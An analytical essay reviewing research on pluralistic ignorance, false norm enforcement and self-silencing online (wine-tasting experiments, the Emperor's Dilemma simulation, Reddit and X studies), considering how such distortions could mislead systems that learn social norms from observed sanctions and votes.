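All these studies rely on people reporting their own views truthfully. Bursztyn and Yang warn that when a view is stigmatized, people's answers about others may be more accurate than their answers about themselves. If so, researchers could mistake respondents' accurate judgments of their community for misperceptions.

O'Gorman's finding is the most exposed to this objection. Berinsky, a political scientist, used data from the National Election Studies to argue that polls overstate support for school integration because some opponents don't reveal their view. His methods also predicted the result of New York's racially charged 1989 mayoral election better than the raw polls did. Some white respondents in O'Gorman's data probably hid their support for segregation too, which would make the exaggeration he found smaller than it looks. But if 20% say they favour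 segregation and the average guess is 40%, the guess is correct only if another 20% favour it and deny it. People also had less reason to hide this view in the 1960s than in 1989. That doesn't make the finding safe, but concealment could more easily halve the exaggeration than eliminate it.

The climate survey is open to the same doubt, because respondents gave their "private" answers to an interviewer, by telephone in rich countries and face to face in poor ones. People can easily say they would give to a good cause and then not pay. For the guess of 43% to be right, 26 of every 69 people who said yes, or nearly four in ten, would have to be insincere. That is a lot, but it is possible when nobody has to follow through. Respondents may also have held others to a tougher standard, by guessing how many would actually pay. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that people underestimate others'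 willingness to give, but the size of the error is uncertain.

Some researchers have used techniques designed for sensitive questions to test whether people answer surveys candidly. Bursztyn and Yang report that misreporting was not a major problem in a study of Hong Kong students' attitudes to protest, or in an experiment on Saudi men's views of women working outside the home. It did matter in a study of social distancing during COVID-19, when admitting to a party meant admitting to endangering others.

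People may also believe their own flattering answers. Psychologists call this false uniqueness, the tendency to think oneself better than the average person. If many people think "I'd give, but most people are selfish", that could produce the climate result without any dishonesty or misleading public behaviour. People may take similar pride in being moderate about alcohol.

The best evidence that vanity doesn't explain these misjudgments comes from cases where people described themselves unflatteringly. At Vassar, which prided itself on its liberalism, students rated themselves as less liberal than their peers. In a 1987 experiment that Miller describes, confused participants admitted that they had not asked for help because they feared embarrassment, but thought the others had kept quiet because they understood. The experiment concerns confusion rather than norms, but it shows people misreading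 behaviour identical to their own.

The Princeton findings are reasonably sound. The result held whichever rating came first, so it did not arise from students describing themselves and then looking for a contrast. In the keg survey, students who felt out of step also felt more alienated and did less to act on their views. Self-flattery alone is unlikely to explain this, though it may have widened the difference.

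Some of these errors may simply reflect uncertainty. If people who have no idea answer "about half", they will overestimate minorities and underestimate majorities. That could account for much of O'Gorman's result and for both halves of Isenberg and Brauer's. It can't fully account for the climate survey, where a pull towards 50% would explain at most 19 of the 26 points, because the average guess and the true figure lie on opposite sides of 50%. Bursztyn and Yang also found that people were no more accurate when the truth lay near the middle of the scale or when researchers paid them for correct answers.

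### Averages and divided groups

A group's average rating can be one that no member gave. If half the students on a campus rate their comfort with drinking at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8, the mean is 5. A student who guesses 8 for "the average student" appears to be 3 points off, but has correctly described half the campus. The error may come from asking for a single average when students fall into two groups, rather than from widespread misunderstanding.

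Prentice and Miller partly anticipated this by asking students both to rate the average student and to give the range that would contain half of all students, which allows a comparison of imagined and real disagreement. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) write that most students believe their peers are "uniformly" more comfortable with campus drinking than they are themselves. If students imagine uniformity where opinions vary, they misjudge the spread as well as the average.

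The climate survey mostly avoids the problem because it asked how many people would give, and a share is meaningful even in a divided country. Its result also doesn't come from pooling unlike countries, since the error appears in all 125. It could still hide divisions within a country. City-dwellers, for example, might judge one another correctly but misjudge everyone else. There is some evidence against such divisions for Isenberg and Brauer's finding, since age, gender, race and region made little difference, though Democrats and members of marginalised groups underestimated support slightly less than others did.

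### Studies that include sanctions

The evidence above compares people's opinions with other people's guesses about them. Testing a norm learner also requires knowing who praised or punished whom in the same group, and very few studies record that. Katz's survey of Syracuse students, the oldest, comes closest. In Miller's account, most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but most consistently voted to keep them out. A vote to exclude someone is a sanction, so a learner that saw only the votes would infer that the members were prejudiced.

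The learner might even be right, since Katz and Allport suspected that the students were rationalising. Their study matches sanctions with private attitudes better than the others do, but its private answers are especially hard to trust. It is therefore better evidence that a large public-private gap is possible than for any estimate of its size.

The global survey records what people say they would do about climate change, and Miller cites research finding that a "loud fringe" writes a disproportionate share of social media comments on the subject. Nobody has compared these two sets of opinions. The commenters are not the survey's respondents, so comparing them would mix any difference between public and private views with the difference between people who post and people who don't.

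De Souza and Schmader (2022) corrected men's mistaken beliefs about how appropriate other men thought it was to stand up for women. Miller reports that the men updated their beliefs but still did not step in when a woman faced sexism. Confronting a sexist remark is a sanction, so correcting the perceived norm did not change the sanctioning. Miller attributes this to people fearing a rebuke from anyone, not only from a majority. In the office example, only 12 of the 100 employees ever criticise an early departure, but someone who leaves in front of ten randomly chosen colleagues has about a three-in-four chance of passing at least one of those 12.

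## Why do people enforce norms they privately reject?

Of the twelve employees who criticise early departures, four privately see nothing wrong with them. These false enforcers matter more to a norm learner than colleagues who stay until six against their own wishes. Staying late doesn't appear in a log of comments, and a learner that also observes behaviour can attribute it to a deadline or a train timetable, whereas a rebuke is harder to explain by anything other than disapproval. The four false enforcers make 12 of the month's 36 critical comments, so a third of the recorded criticism comes from people who don't privately disapprove.

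Rebukes also influence bystanders. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) studied dictator games, in which one player decides how to share money with another. It compared punishment by the victim of an unfair split with punishment by an uninvolved third party. Observers were more likely to conclude that unfair sharing was unusual and unacceptable when the third party did the punishing. Most people who criticize a colleague for leaving the office early are also third parties, since the early departure seldom harms them.

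Fear of sanctions explains why people comply with a norm they dislike, but it doesn't by itself explain why they enforce it. Sometimes they are required to, as when an honour code punishes students who fail to report a cheat. For cases without such a duty, Willer and colleagues propose that true believers distrust mere conformity, because a person may conform only to win approval. Conformists therefore worry about being found out, and they worry more than they need to, since liars tend to overestimate how easily others can detect their lies. This worry gives them a reason to criticise people who break the norm, which is an easy way to look like a believer.

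### The wine and the unreadable essay

To test this explanation, Willer and colleagues invited 52 undergraduates to a wine tasting. Each tasted three samples, A, B and C, all from the same bottle of non-alcoholic wine. The researchers had added vinegar to C. Participants believed they were exchanging ratings by computer with five other students, but the computer supplied those ratings. Four simulated tasters went first, rating A very high and B very low, even lower than C. The participant rated the wines next. A sixth taster, the deviant, then gave B the same top mark as A.

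In the second stage, everyone graded everyone else's tasting ability. Half the participants believed these grades would stay anonymous. The others had to announce theirs to the group before anyone else did.

The second experiment replaced the wine with an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written as deliberate nonsense, which the researchers attributed to an invented Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students who graded it privately gave it 1.56 on average, between a C and a D. Sixty others who graded it publicly, after four simulated students had praised it, gave it 2.73 on average, about a B minus. A simulated deviant then harshly criticized the essay, and the sixty students graded one another as before, either anonymously or in public.

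The table shows whom the participants graded more highly, the deviant or the four who agreed with one another:

| | Anonymous grades | Public grades |
|---|---|---|
| Wine: participant had conformed | The deviant | The four |
| Wine: participant had not conformed | The deviant | The deviant |
| Essay: participant had conformed | About equal | The four |
| Essay: participant had not conformed | The deviant | The deviant, by more |

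Only people who had conformed turned against the deviant, and in the wine study they did so only in public. We would expect this if they were hiding their insincerity. If they had simply changed their minds, their anonymous grades would have changed too.

The researchers inferred private beliefs from these anonymous grades because asking people directly might have pushed them to act consistently with their answers. Some of the 27 participants who rated B below A may have been sincere, since eleven others rated B *above* A and so evidently tasted a difference between identical wines. But sincere participants should have preferred the four in private as well, which would weaken the pattern in the table rather than create it. The essay result is harder to interpret, because conformists who privately graded both sides alike may have had no firm opinion and publicly overstated a view they barely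 held. That would still mislead a norm learner, as in the office example, where the seventy see nothing wrong with leaving but don't oppose staying late on principle.

False enforcement also seems to need some doubt about who is right. In a pilot with 18 participants, the simulated tasters praised the vinegary wine and marked down a good one. The participants didn't conform and rated the good wine 3.83 and the vinegary one 2.78. When social pressure is weak, people may falsely enforce a judgement they doubt, but not one they know to be absurd.

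### Does enforcing make a person look sincere?

This explanation works only if enforcement convinces others that the enforcer is sincere. Willer and colleagues gave 45 students the same essay and told them about three earlier readers. Readers A and B had praised it in a group discussion, and C had criticised it. Half the students learned that A then scored B's competence at 8 out of 10 and C's at 3. The other half learned that A gave both of them 5. All the students then guessed how A had rated the essay beforehand in a confidential questionnaire. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 among students told that A had marked C down, and 6.31 among the others. Students who thought poorly of the essay themselves were no more sceptical of A than the rest.

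A weakness of this comparison is that equal marks are a reason to doubt A's enthusiasm, since a reader who loved the essay would think better of B than of C. Some of the difference may reflect suspicion of the equal marks, and the study didn't include a reader who said nothing about the others.

The main challenge to this finding comes from Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), who argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences are often alert to ulterior motives. They expect audiences to be suspicious where people might have a strategic reason to enforce a norm and where enforcing it takes initiative, because the enforcer could have kept quiet and claimed not to have noticed. Reader A could not keep quiet, since the experimenter asked everyone for scores, so the two findings are compatible. In the office, a false enforcer is fairly safe when the boss asks for opinions in a meeting, but may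 arouse suspicion by volunteering a remark at five o'clock. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan conclude that norms may often be *under*enforced, because people seldom have a mandate to speak up.

### The Emperor's Dilemma

Before the experiments took place, Centola and colleagues simulated whether a few believers could draw a whole community into enforcing a norm that nearly everyone dislikes. The simulation has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In the basic case, five are true believers, who have a conviction *S* of 1 and always comply. The other 995 are disbelievers, whose convictions against the norm are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. At the start, all agents act on their own beliefs and nobody enforces anything.

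Let *P* be the share of an agent's neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who press others to break it. Let *K* be the cost of enforcing, set at 0.125. The agents then follow three rules:

- A disbeliever complies if *P* > *S*.
- A disbeliever who complies also enforces the norm if *P* > *S* + *K*.
- An agent acting on its own belief presses others to do the same if *S* × *W* > *K*, where *W* is the share of neighbours acting against that belief.

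A disbeliever with a conviction of 0.2 complies if two of her eight neighbours enforce the norm and none opposes it, because *P* is then 0.25. If a third neighbour joins them, *P* rises to 0.375, which is above her threshold of 0.325 for enforcing, so she starts enforcing too. A true believer needs less provocation and starts enforcing when two neighbours deviate.

When three believers are placed side by side, they see deviance all around them and start enforcing. A disbeliever who borders all three may push back at first, but faces a *P* of 0.375, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of disbelievers into enforcers. These new enforcers add to the pressure on the next row, and enforcement spreads across the grid. Once everyone near the believers complies, the believers have no reason to go on enforcing. In one representative run, everyone except the true believers was enforcing the norm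 by step 80.

A learner that counted enforcers at that point would find almost unanimous support for a norm that hardly anyone wants, because every agent enforces it except the few who want it. Willer and colleagues suggest that the same could happen in real groups, where enforcement would become a sign of private doubt if believers left it to anxious recruits.

The cascade depends heavily on who can see whom. If all 1,000 agents observe one another, five believers produce a *P* of only about 0.005, and nobody joins them. A cascade then starts only if about a third of the population are believers. Scattering five believers among local neighbourhoods usually fails too, because a disbeliever with one believer among its neighbours has a *P* of at most 0.125, which never exceeds *S* + *K*. Clustered believers do start a cascade, even when they face an equal number of opponents with equally strong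 convictions.

Ties between distant agents make cascades less likely, although they help rumours and diseases to spread. When Centola and colleagues replaced more than about 1% of local ties with random ones, cascades weakened, and above 10% they stopped. This is because an agent needs several enforcing neighbours before it enforces, and rewiring leaves nearby agents with fewer neighbours in common. The researchers call this a sampling problem because disbelievers overestimate support when they see an unrepresentative part of the population. A norm learner that sees everyone's sanctions would avoid that error early on, but after the cascade a complete record would mislead it as badly as a partial one.

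When Centola and colleagues also let false enforcers gradually come to believe in the norm, the norm collapsed. Converts no longer had any disbelief to hide, so they stopped enforcing, and the pressure on the remaining disbelievers fell. Deviance began to spread rapidly around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply. In this model, a drop in enforcement can therefore follow a rise in private support.

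These results show what could happen if people behaved according to the three rules. The low ceiling on disbelievers' convictions and the idea that pressure makes people enforce as well as comply are both assumptions. The wine and essay experiments support the second assumption, but they don't test whether enforcement spreads from person to person.

### Punishing for an audience, and without one

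People also have reputational reasons to enforce norms they like. In *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, Jordan and Kteily (2023) ran four studies with 10,343 Americans. Some participants decided whether to sign real petitions, such as one to dismiss Los Angeles's police chief over a remark about George Floyd's death. Others judged the signers and divided 50 cents with them. On a 100-point scale, Democrats rated signers 24 points more favourably than non-signers. The gap was 22 points among Republicans, who had a different petition. Signers also received more money.

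Participants responded to these incentives. When they knew that a strong partisan from their own side would see their decision, 30% of Democrats signed, compared with 19% when the evaluator would not see it. Among Republicans, the figures were 25% and 15%. With a weakly partisan evaluator, the increases were only 4 or 5 points and statistically marginal.

By these figures, more than a third of the people who signed in front of a strongly partisan audience would not have signed without one. But these extra signers may not be false enforcers. Jordan and Kteily chose petitions that they expected each party's supporters to like, so some people may have agreed with the petition but not bothered to sign it without an audience. The experiment shows that an audience increases punishment, but it can't measure how much of the increase is insincere.

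An audience also made some of the punishment hastier. The share of people who signed without opening either of two articles giving the other side rose from 10% to 16% among Democrats and from 12% to 20% among Republicans. Evaluators generally preferred signers who had considered the other side, though they saw those who hadn't as more loyal to the cause. *Punitive but Discerning* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that reputation encourages punishment even when it is unclear whether the target deserves it, but encourages it at least as much when the case is clear. People who punish for an audience still seem to consider what that audience will think is fair.

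Yet between 15% and 22% of participants signed when the evaluator could see nothing. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) offers stronger evidence that people punish without hoping to impress or teach anyone. In its game, 111 men in Zurich could pay to reduce the earnings of a player who had been trusted with money and had returned none, a quarter or half of it. Even when the target would never find out, the men punished more if the player had returned nothing than if the player had returned a fair share. They also punished more when the player had chosen the amount than when a computer had, so envy of the other player's earnings can't fully explain the punishment. They punished more often, and more heavily, when the target would learn of it.

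The men mostly denied wanting retribution when asked afterwards about their motives, and their answers did not predict how much they punished in secret. Researchers therefore can't separate sincere sanctions from insincere ones just by asking people why they punish.

Anonymity does not guarantee sincerity either. Jordan and Rand (2019) argue in *Signaling when no one is watching* that people often use the rule of thumb that their reputation is at stake, even in anonymous encounters where it isn't. If so, some social pressure may still affect the anonymous grades in the wine study and anonymous votes online. In a game described in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, observation increased spending on punishment, but 57.6% of the 443 participants spent nothing to punish a selfish player. A learner may therefore learn little about whether onlookers approve of an act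 from seeing it go unpunished.

### When beliefs lag behind attitudes

People can misjudge one another's attitudes even if nobody is posing. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model a population choosing between an old norm and a new one. In the office, the old norm would be staying until six and the new one leaving at five. Each person has a private attitude *y*, from −1 (firmly for the old norm) to 1 (firmly for the new), and a belief *ỹ* about the average attitude of others. Each then chooses an action *x*: support the new norm (1), support the old one (−1) or abstain (0). People pick the action with the highest utility:

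*u* = *bx* − *c*|*x*| + *k*₁*yx* + *k*₂*ỹx*.

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm and *c* is the cost of taking any side. The weight *k*₁ measures how much people mind acting against their own attitude, and *k*₂ measures how much they mind going against what they think others want. Gavrilets and colleagues assume that "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish deviance, have a low *k*₁ and a high *k*₂. They assume the reverse for "loose" cultures, which tolerate more deviance.

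Suppose an employee mildly favours leaving at five (*y* = 0.3) but thinks her colleagues are strongly against it (*ỹ* = −0.7). Let *b* and *c* both be 0.2. With invented values for the two weights, her utilities are:

| | *k*₁ | *k*₂ | Support leaving | Abstain | Support staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.53 |
| In between | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Tight | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.57 | 0 | 0.17 |

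The woman's beliefs are the same in all three offices, but she supports leaving in the loose one, says nothing in the middle one, and supports staying in the tight one. A learner that inferred her attitude from her actions would be right only in the loose office.

After acting, people revise their attitudes and their beliefs about others:

*y*′ = *y* + α₁(*x* − *y*) + β₁|*x̄*|(*x̄* − *y*) + γ₁*b*

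*ỹ*′ = *ỹ* + α₂(*y* − *ỹ*) + β₂(*x̄* − *ỹ*) + γ₂*b*

The average action among those who take a side is *x̄*. A person's attitude moves towards their own behaviour and towards what others do, and the new norm's benefit also affects it directly. Their beliefs about others move towards their own attitude, because people assume that others resemble them, and towards the behaviour they observe. The benefit also affects beliefs, but the model assumes that in loose cultures it affects attitudes more.

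Since the two equations work at different speeds, a gap can open between them. If an employee's attitude shifts from −0.8 to −0.3, she still honestly supports staying until six, so her colleagues see no change and have little reason to revise their view of her. If many people soften like this, the average attitude moves a long way before behaviour does. The first few who switch sides barely affect the average action, and even they don't immediately assume that others have changed too.

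In the simulations, individuals may misjudge the average attitude at the start, but their errors cancel out. A gap then opens between the average attitude and the average belief about it. In loose cultures the gap peaks sooner and higher, because attitudes change fast and beliefs lag behind. In tight cultures everything changes more slowly and the gap lasts longer. By step 25,000 it has disappeared in both. Preference falsification falls steadily from the start, so pluralistic ignorance can be widespread even when few people are misrepresenting themselves. A learner that screened out insincere statements could therefore still make this error.

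Israel before its 1992 election may be a real case of such a lag. *Growing Unpopular Norms* (Merdes, 2017) recounts that private opinion moved towards returning territory, while Israelis' impression of the national mood hardly changed until the election revealed the shift. The researchers who studied the case attributed much of the lag to the incumbent government's influence over what people heard, a factor Gavrilets and colleagues leave out of their model.

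The comparison of tight and loose cultures is more speculative. Gavrilets and colleagues chose how tightness affects each weight from theory rather than data, so the contrast partly reflects their assumptions. They cite a study of 55 countries that found more pluralistic ignorance about climate in looser cultures, and suggest that the study may have surveyed those cultures when pluralistic ignorance was near its peak. But the model would also fit the opposite finding if the survey had come later, when loose cultures had caught up and tight ones had not. Deciding between these readings would require repeated surveys and some idea of how long a step lasts. The researchers estimate that 500 steps could mean 50 days for recycling or 40 years for abortion. The model also has no separate act of punishment, so it can explain why employees misjudge one another's attitudes, but not why four of them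 scold colleagues for doing something they don't mind.

### Does false enforcement happen outside the laboratory?

The participants in the wine and essay studies were strangers at computer terminals who were unlikely to meet again. Willer and colleagues suspect that false enforcement would be more common in groups whose approval people depend on, such as religious or military groups. They also expect it to be rarer when enforcement has a downside for the enforcer, which it didn't in their experiments. An office worker who criticizes a colleague depends on her colleagues and risks annoying them, so the laboratory results could overstate or understate how common false enforcement is in offices. The experiments also concerned opinions about wine and prose, and disagreeing with a rule about how colleagues should behave may feel quite different.

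Evidence of false enforcement in real communities is scarce. Merdes points out that none of the field studies he reviews, which include the research on student drinking, prison guards and segregation, offers any. This may be because false enforcement is hard to detect. Willer and colleagues begin with the mass suicide at Jonestown in 1978, where a crowd shouted down Christine Miller, the one member who argued against it. Some of those who shouted may have been hiding their own doubts, but nobody can find out now.

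The closest field evidence comes from James Kitts's 2003 study of five vegetarian housing cooperatives, which Centola and colleagues describe. Members overestimated support for dietary rules that the cooperatives enforced publicly and members broke privately. This doesn't prove that members privately rejected the rules, because someone who secretly eats meat may still think the rule against it is right. Kitts also found that close local friendships made members' perceptions more accurate, since people admitted their lapses to friends. In the Emperor's Dilemma, close local ties allow the illusion of support to spread, but its agents cannot confide in one another.

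## Who stays silent, and how does silence change the record?

False enforcers mislead a norm learner by adding criticism they don't mean. Most people in the invented office add nothing, since 84 of the 100 never comment on early departures. Their silence would do little harm if one person in six on each side spoke up, and each spoke once. About 30% of the comments would then be critical, which is the share of people who privately disapprove. Even if everyone who speaks is sincere, the record becomes misleading when one side is more willing to speak than the other, or when a few people speak far more often than the rest.

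### Feeling outnumbered on Reddit

Opinions that people don't post are missing from the record, so researchers have to ask about them. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed members of twelve Reddit communities devoted to politics and social issues. They needed topics that members thought fit for discussion but might avoid. Because existing posts would mostly contain opinions people already felt safe posting, they had a language model propose topics and asked members to check them. They used eleven, including abortion, voter ID laws and drone warfare.

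For each topic, participants picked whichever of two opposing views they agreed with more, then rated how far they and most of the community agreed with it. Next they imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet put that view forward. They rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post it under their main account, and how likely to upvote it if someone else did. Zhao and colleagues classed participants as outnumbered if they thought most members disagreed with their view or were neutral. A rating of 5 or more counted as likely:

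| | Feel in the majority | Feel outnumbered |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to post the view | 47.2% or 52.8% | 27.9% |
| Likely to upvote it | 83.0% | 65.4% |

People who felt outnumbered stayed silent in 72.1% of cases, if we count those who answered "neither likely nor unlikely" as silent. But about half of those who felt they were in the majority would have stayed silent too. (Zhao and colleagues give both 47.2% and 52.8% for the majority's willingness to post. These add up to 100%, so one may be the share who would not.) The difference between the two groups distorts the record, and we can't tell how large that difference is from the 72.1% alone.

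The evidence for that difference is reasonably good but not extensive. The 439 responses come from 58 people, and judging by the average ratings, only about a hundred concerned views on which people felt outnumbered. After adjusting for factors including how strongly people held a view and how often they normally post, feeling outnumbered lowered the likelihood of posting by 0.76 points on the seven-point scale. The pattern held for ten of the eleven topics, with drone warfare the exception.

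The survey recorded only how willing participants said they were to post, and people may be braver or more timid in a questionnaire than in a real argument. It also left out views that participants thought the community shouldn't allow, so silence about the most unwelcome opinions could be even greater.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the links posted on r/politics, a large community for American political news, with the politics of its members. They found that 74.4% of links went to liberal-leaning sources, while 58.6% of the active members they surveyed were liberal. Silence alone could produce a similar gap. If all the liberal members felt they were in the majority, everyone else felt outnumbered, and both groups posted at the rates in the table, liberals would write between 70% and 73% of the posts, close to the 74.4% found for links.

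The match is suggestive, but other explanations would fit as well. Liberal members may enjoy sharing news more, or there may be more liberal outlets to link to. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is based on ratings of news sources and the other on people's descriptions of themselves. The calculation also leaves out the links to unrated sources, which were about four in ten of the total.

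Participants reported whether they *felt* outnumbered, but the survey did not measure whether they were. In the office, the seventy who see nothing wrong with leaving at five guess on average that 62 colleagues disapprove. They would feel outnumbered and keep quiet although they are the majority, which can remove the most common opinion from the record. The Classifier Norm Model codes silence as approval. That would happen to be right about these people, but a learner can't tell their silence from that of colleagues who disapprove.

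### Are votes more honest than comments?

Because Reddit votes are anonymous, fear should affect them less than it affects comments, and the survey results suggest that it does. People who felt outnumbered were still less likely to upvote their own view, but the gap was smaller in relative terms and was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustments. They would also have upvoted 53.3% of the views they wouldn't post. If r/politics members upvoted at the rates in the table, liberal views would get about 64% of the votes, much closer to the 58.6% of members who are liberal. This supports ValueScope's reliance on votes, although the upvoting analysis wasn't part of the original research plan.

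Fear may not explain all of the remaining gap. Zhao and colleagues point out that an upvote can also mean that something is worth the community's attention, and people may think a minority view is less worth promoting even when they share it. A learner that treats votes only as a sign of approval would mistake these missing upvotes for disagreement.

Survey participants were also more willing to post minority views in communities they perceived as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more submissions. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected moderation to make people feel safer. The survey covered only twelve communities and was not an experiment, so the result could reflect many other differences between them. If it holds up, it complicates the proposal by Leibo and colleagues that systems should learn norms from moderators' past decisions, because the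 communities that supply the most decisions may also be the ones where dissenters say the least.

People sometimes keep speaking up after learning they are in the minority. *r/AmItheAsshole* is a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters can attach a standard label, such as "not the asshole", and after 18 hours the community announces the label whose comments have received the most upvotes in total. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, compared what people wrote before and after that announcement in 4,695 discussions.

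Disagreement among the judgements stayed about level after the verdict, whereas it should have fallen if dissenters had gone silent once they knew the result. Judgements of every kind became rarer. Around half of all comments contained no judgement before the verdict, and that share rose afterwards. One likely reason is that commenters have less incentive to judge once their judgements no longer count towards the result. Only 1% of users came back to judge again, so almost all the later judgements came from new arrivals, and the study can't show whether any particular dissenter went quiet. It does show that sanctioning can fall for reasons unrelated to fear or private attitudes.

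### A few people, many reactions

Even when nobody is afraid to speak, some people talk much more than others. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, evenly split over whether swearing is acceptable. Twenty of them comment on the subject 30 times each in a year, and fifteen of those twenty dislike swearing. Another hundred members, evenly split, comment once each, and the rest only read. Of the year's 700 comments, 500 are critical of swearing, or 71%. If we count each commenter once, the figure falls to 54%, close to the true 50%.

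That correction works much better in the forum than in the office, where it only lowered the figure from 90% to 75%. Most of the distortion in the forum comes from repetition, while in the office it comes from who speaks at all. An observer can detect repetition by counting each person's comments, but can't tell from those counts how silence has skewed the record.

Votes can have the same problem. In *r/AmItheAsshole*, the verdict depends on the sum of upvotes across all comments with the same label, so someone who upvotes thirty comments with one label has thirty times the influence of someone who upvotes one. Hiding voters' names doesn't correct this, and a learner that receives only the totals cannot count each voter once.

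Zhao and colleagues describe most members of online communities as "lurkers", who read without posting. According to earlier research cited in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a small fraction of very active users and automated accounts supplies much of the engagement on social media. Neither team measured how unequal participation is, and it surely varies between platforms, but a learner has no reason to assume that its data represent members equally.

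Visible condemnation can differ sharply from wider opinion. In 2019, after a racist photo of Virginia's governor surfaced, social media users condemned him almost unanimously and leading politicians called on him to resign. According to Zhao and colleagues, a poll then found that Virginians, especially Black Virginians, were more in favour of his staying. Many of the people condemning him online presumably did not live in Virginia, and a person can deplore the photo without wanting a resignation. Still, a system that learned Virginians' standards from the posts would have been wrong about whether they wanted him to resign.

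Readers can add to the distortion by seeing more anger in a post than its author felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a post, and asked other people to judge the outrage from the post alone. These readers saw more outrage than the authors reported, particularly if they used social media a lot to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the whole group's. Some authors may have understated their anger to the researchers. But if the readers were wrong, a system trained on readers' labels of outrage would learn their exaggeration too, and counting each author only once wouldn't remove it.

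### When everyone has to answer

Reddit users can keep an awkward opinion to themselves, but students in an experiment by the economist Luca Braghieri had to give an answer. For *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024), Braghieri surveyed 1,699 undergraduates at two Californian universities. They rated from 0 to 10 their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects, such as removing Confederate statues or requiring professors to give trigger warnings. Braghieri promised complete anonymity to some students, chosen at random. He told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and in the last of the three rounds they also saw their own names on the screen.

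Students who expected an audience gave answers closer to the view that people on campus considered more acceptable. The shift was small, ranging from 0.11 to 0.33 points on the eleven-point scale for the eight sensitive statements used in every round. Answers to uncontroversial statements, such as one about abolishing the penny, hardly changed. Public answers would serve a norm learner quite well if its only task were to estimate the average opinion on these campuses.

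Public answers were much worse than private ones at revealing what individual students thought. Before the last round's survey, students decided how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for transgender women's inclusion in women's sports. Braghieri tested whether a student's answer about transgender athletes predicted a donation. Given one student who donated and one who didn't, a prediction based on private answers would rank the donor higher about 83% of the time, compared with 73% for public answers and 50% for guessing. Public answers were also worse at predicting who identified as a Democrat (75% against 82%). Orlando, in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, reports that public statements were 30% to 50% less informative overall, as measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one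 thing reduces uncertainty about another.

How can such a small shift destroy so much information? Braghieri's model offers an explanation. Each student chooses a public answer *x* to maximise

*u* = *ς* · *s* · *r* · E(*π* | *x*) − *c*(*x*, *π*).

Here *π* is her private position, on a scale where higher positions earn more esteem, and E(*π* | *x*) is the position her audience infers from what she says, *x*. The weight *ς* is how much she cares about esteem, *s* is how sensitive the topic is, and *r* is the share of the audience that will learn her answer. Finally, *c* is how much she loses by misstating her view, which grows as *x* moves away from *π*. In Kuran's model, a person's reputation depends on how many others publicly take the same side, whereas in Braghieri's it depends on what the audience concludes about her, and a sophisticated audience knows that people exaggerate.

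Suppose every student adds two points to her true position. A listener who knows this can subtract two and recover everyone's opinion exactly. Now suppose half the students add two points and the other half add nothing, because they care less about esteem. A public answer of 7 may come from a student whose true position is 7 or from one whose true position is 5, and the listener can't tell which. Braghieri calls this scrambling. A listener who knows that the average exaggeration is one point can still correct the group's average, but can't tell how divided the group is.

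In the experiment, independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats did. Braghieri (2021), an earlier version of the paper that covers only the first round, found that the gap between liberal students and the rest was one and a half times as large in private as in public. A norm learner on that campus would get the average roughly right but overestimate how much the students agreed with one another. That mistake matters if the learner treats apparent agreement as a reason to enforce a rule.

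Students weren't very good at correcting for the pressure. Braghieri showed public answers to a separate group and asked them to estimate the private ones. Orlando writes that they tended to take their peers' answers at face value unless they were reminded about social image, in which case they tended to correct too much. In an earlier version of the task, students first saw two examples of how public answers compared with private ones, and they showed no general tendency to overcorrect. Braghieri thinks the examples probably made the difference. People can know that others exaggerate without knowing by how much, and a few matched pairs of public and private answers may be enough to give them a rough idea.

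*Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* (2024) offers contrary evidence. In its two online discussion experiments, observers inferred private opinion most accurately when social incentives were strongest. They were fairly good at allowing for people hiding or adjusting unpopular views, but worse at allowing for other distortions, such as people's reluctance to repeat an unoriginal opinion, which appeared when peer pressure was low.

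Reluctance to repeat what others have said is easy to overlook because it affects popular views most. If ten people have already said that leaving at five is fine, an eleventh person may see no point in repeating it. Zhao and colleagues' survey ruled this out by asking participants to imagine that nobody had yet expressed their view. In a real discussion, this reluctance could partly offset the silence of people who feel outnumbered, so the gap in actual comments may be smaller than the survey suggests.

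### When X hid the likes

If people hold back approval because they fear onlookers, they should express more of it when others can't see who is approving. The social media platform X provided a large test on June 12, 2024, when it stopped showing users who had liked other people's posts. Chuai and colleagues collected 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, with over 324 million likes in total, from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after it. Some accounts belonged to people whom users might hesitate to endorse openly, such as politicians, political influencers, extremists and sex workers. Users risked little by endorsing others, such as actors, singers and gamers.

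The researchers compared likes for the risky accounts with likes for the safe ones, and then with reposts on the risky accounts, because reposts remained public. Neither comparison showed a detectable rise in likes for the risky accounts. Those likes rose 1% relative to likes for the safe accounts (95% confidence interval −2.3% to 4.4%) and fell 1% relative to reposts. The results were similar four months later.

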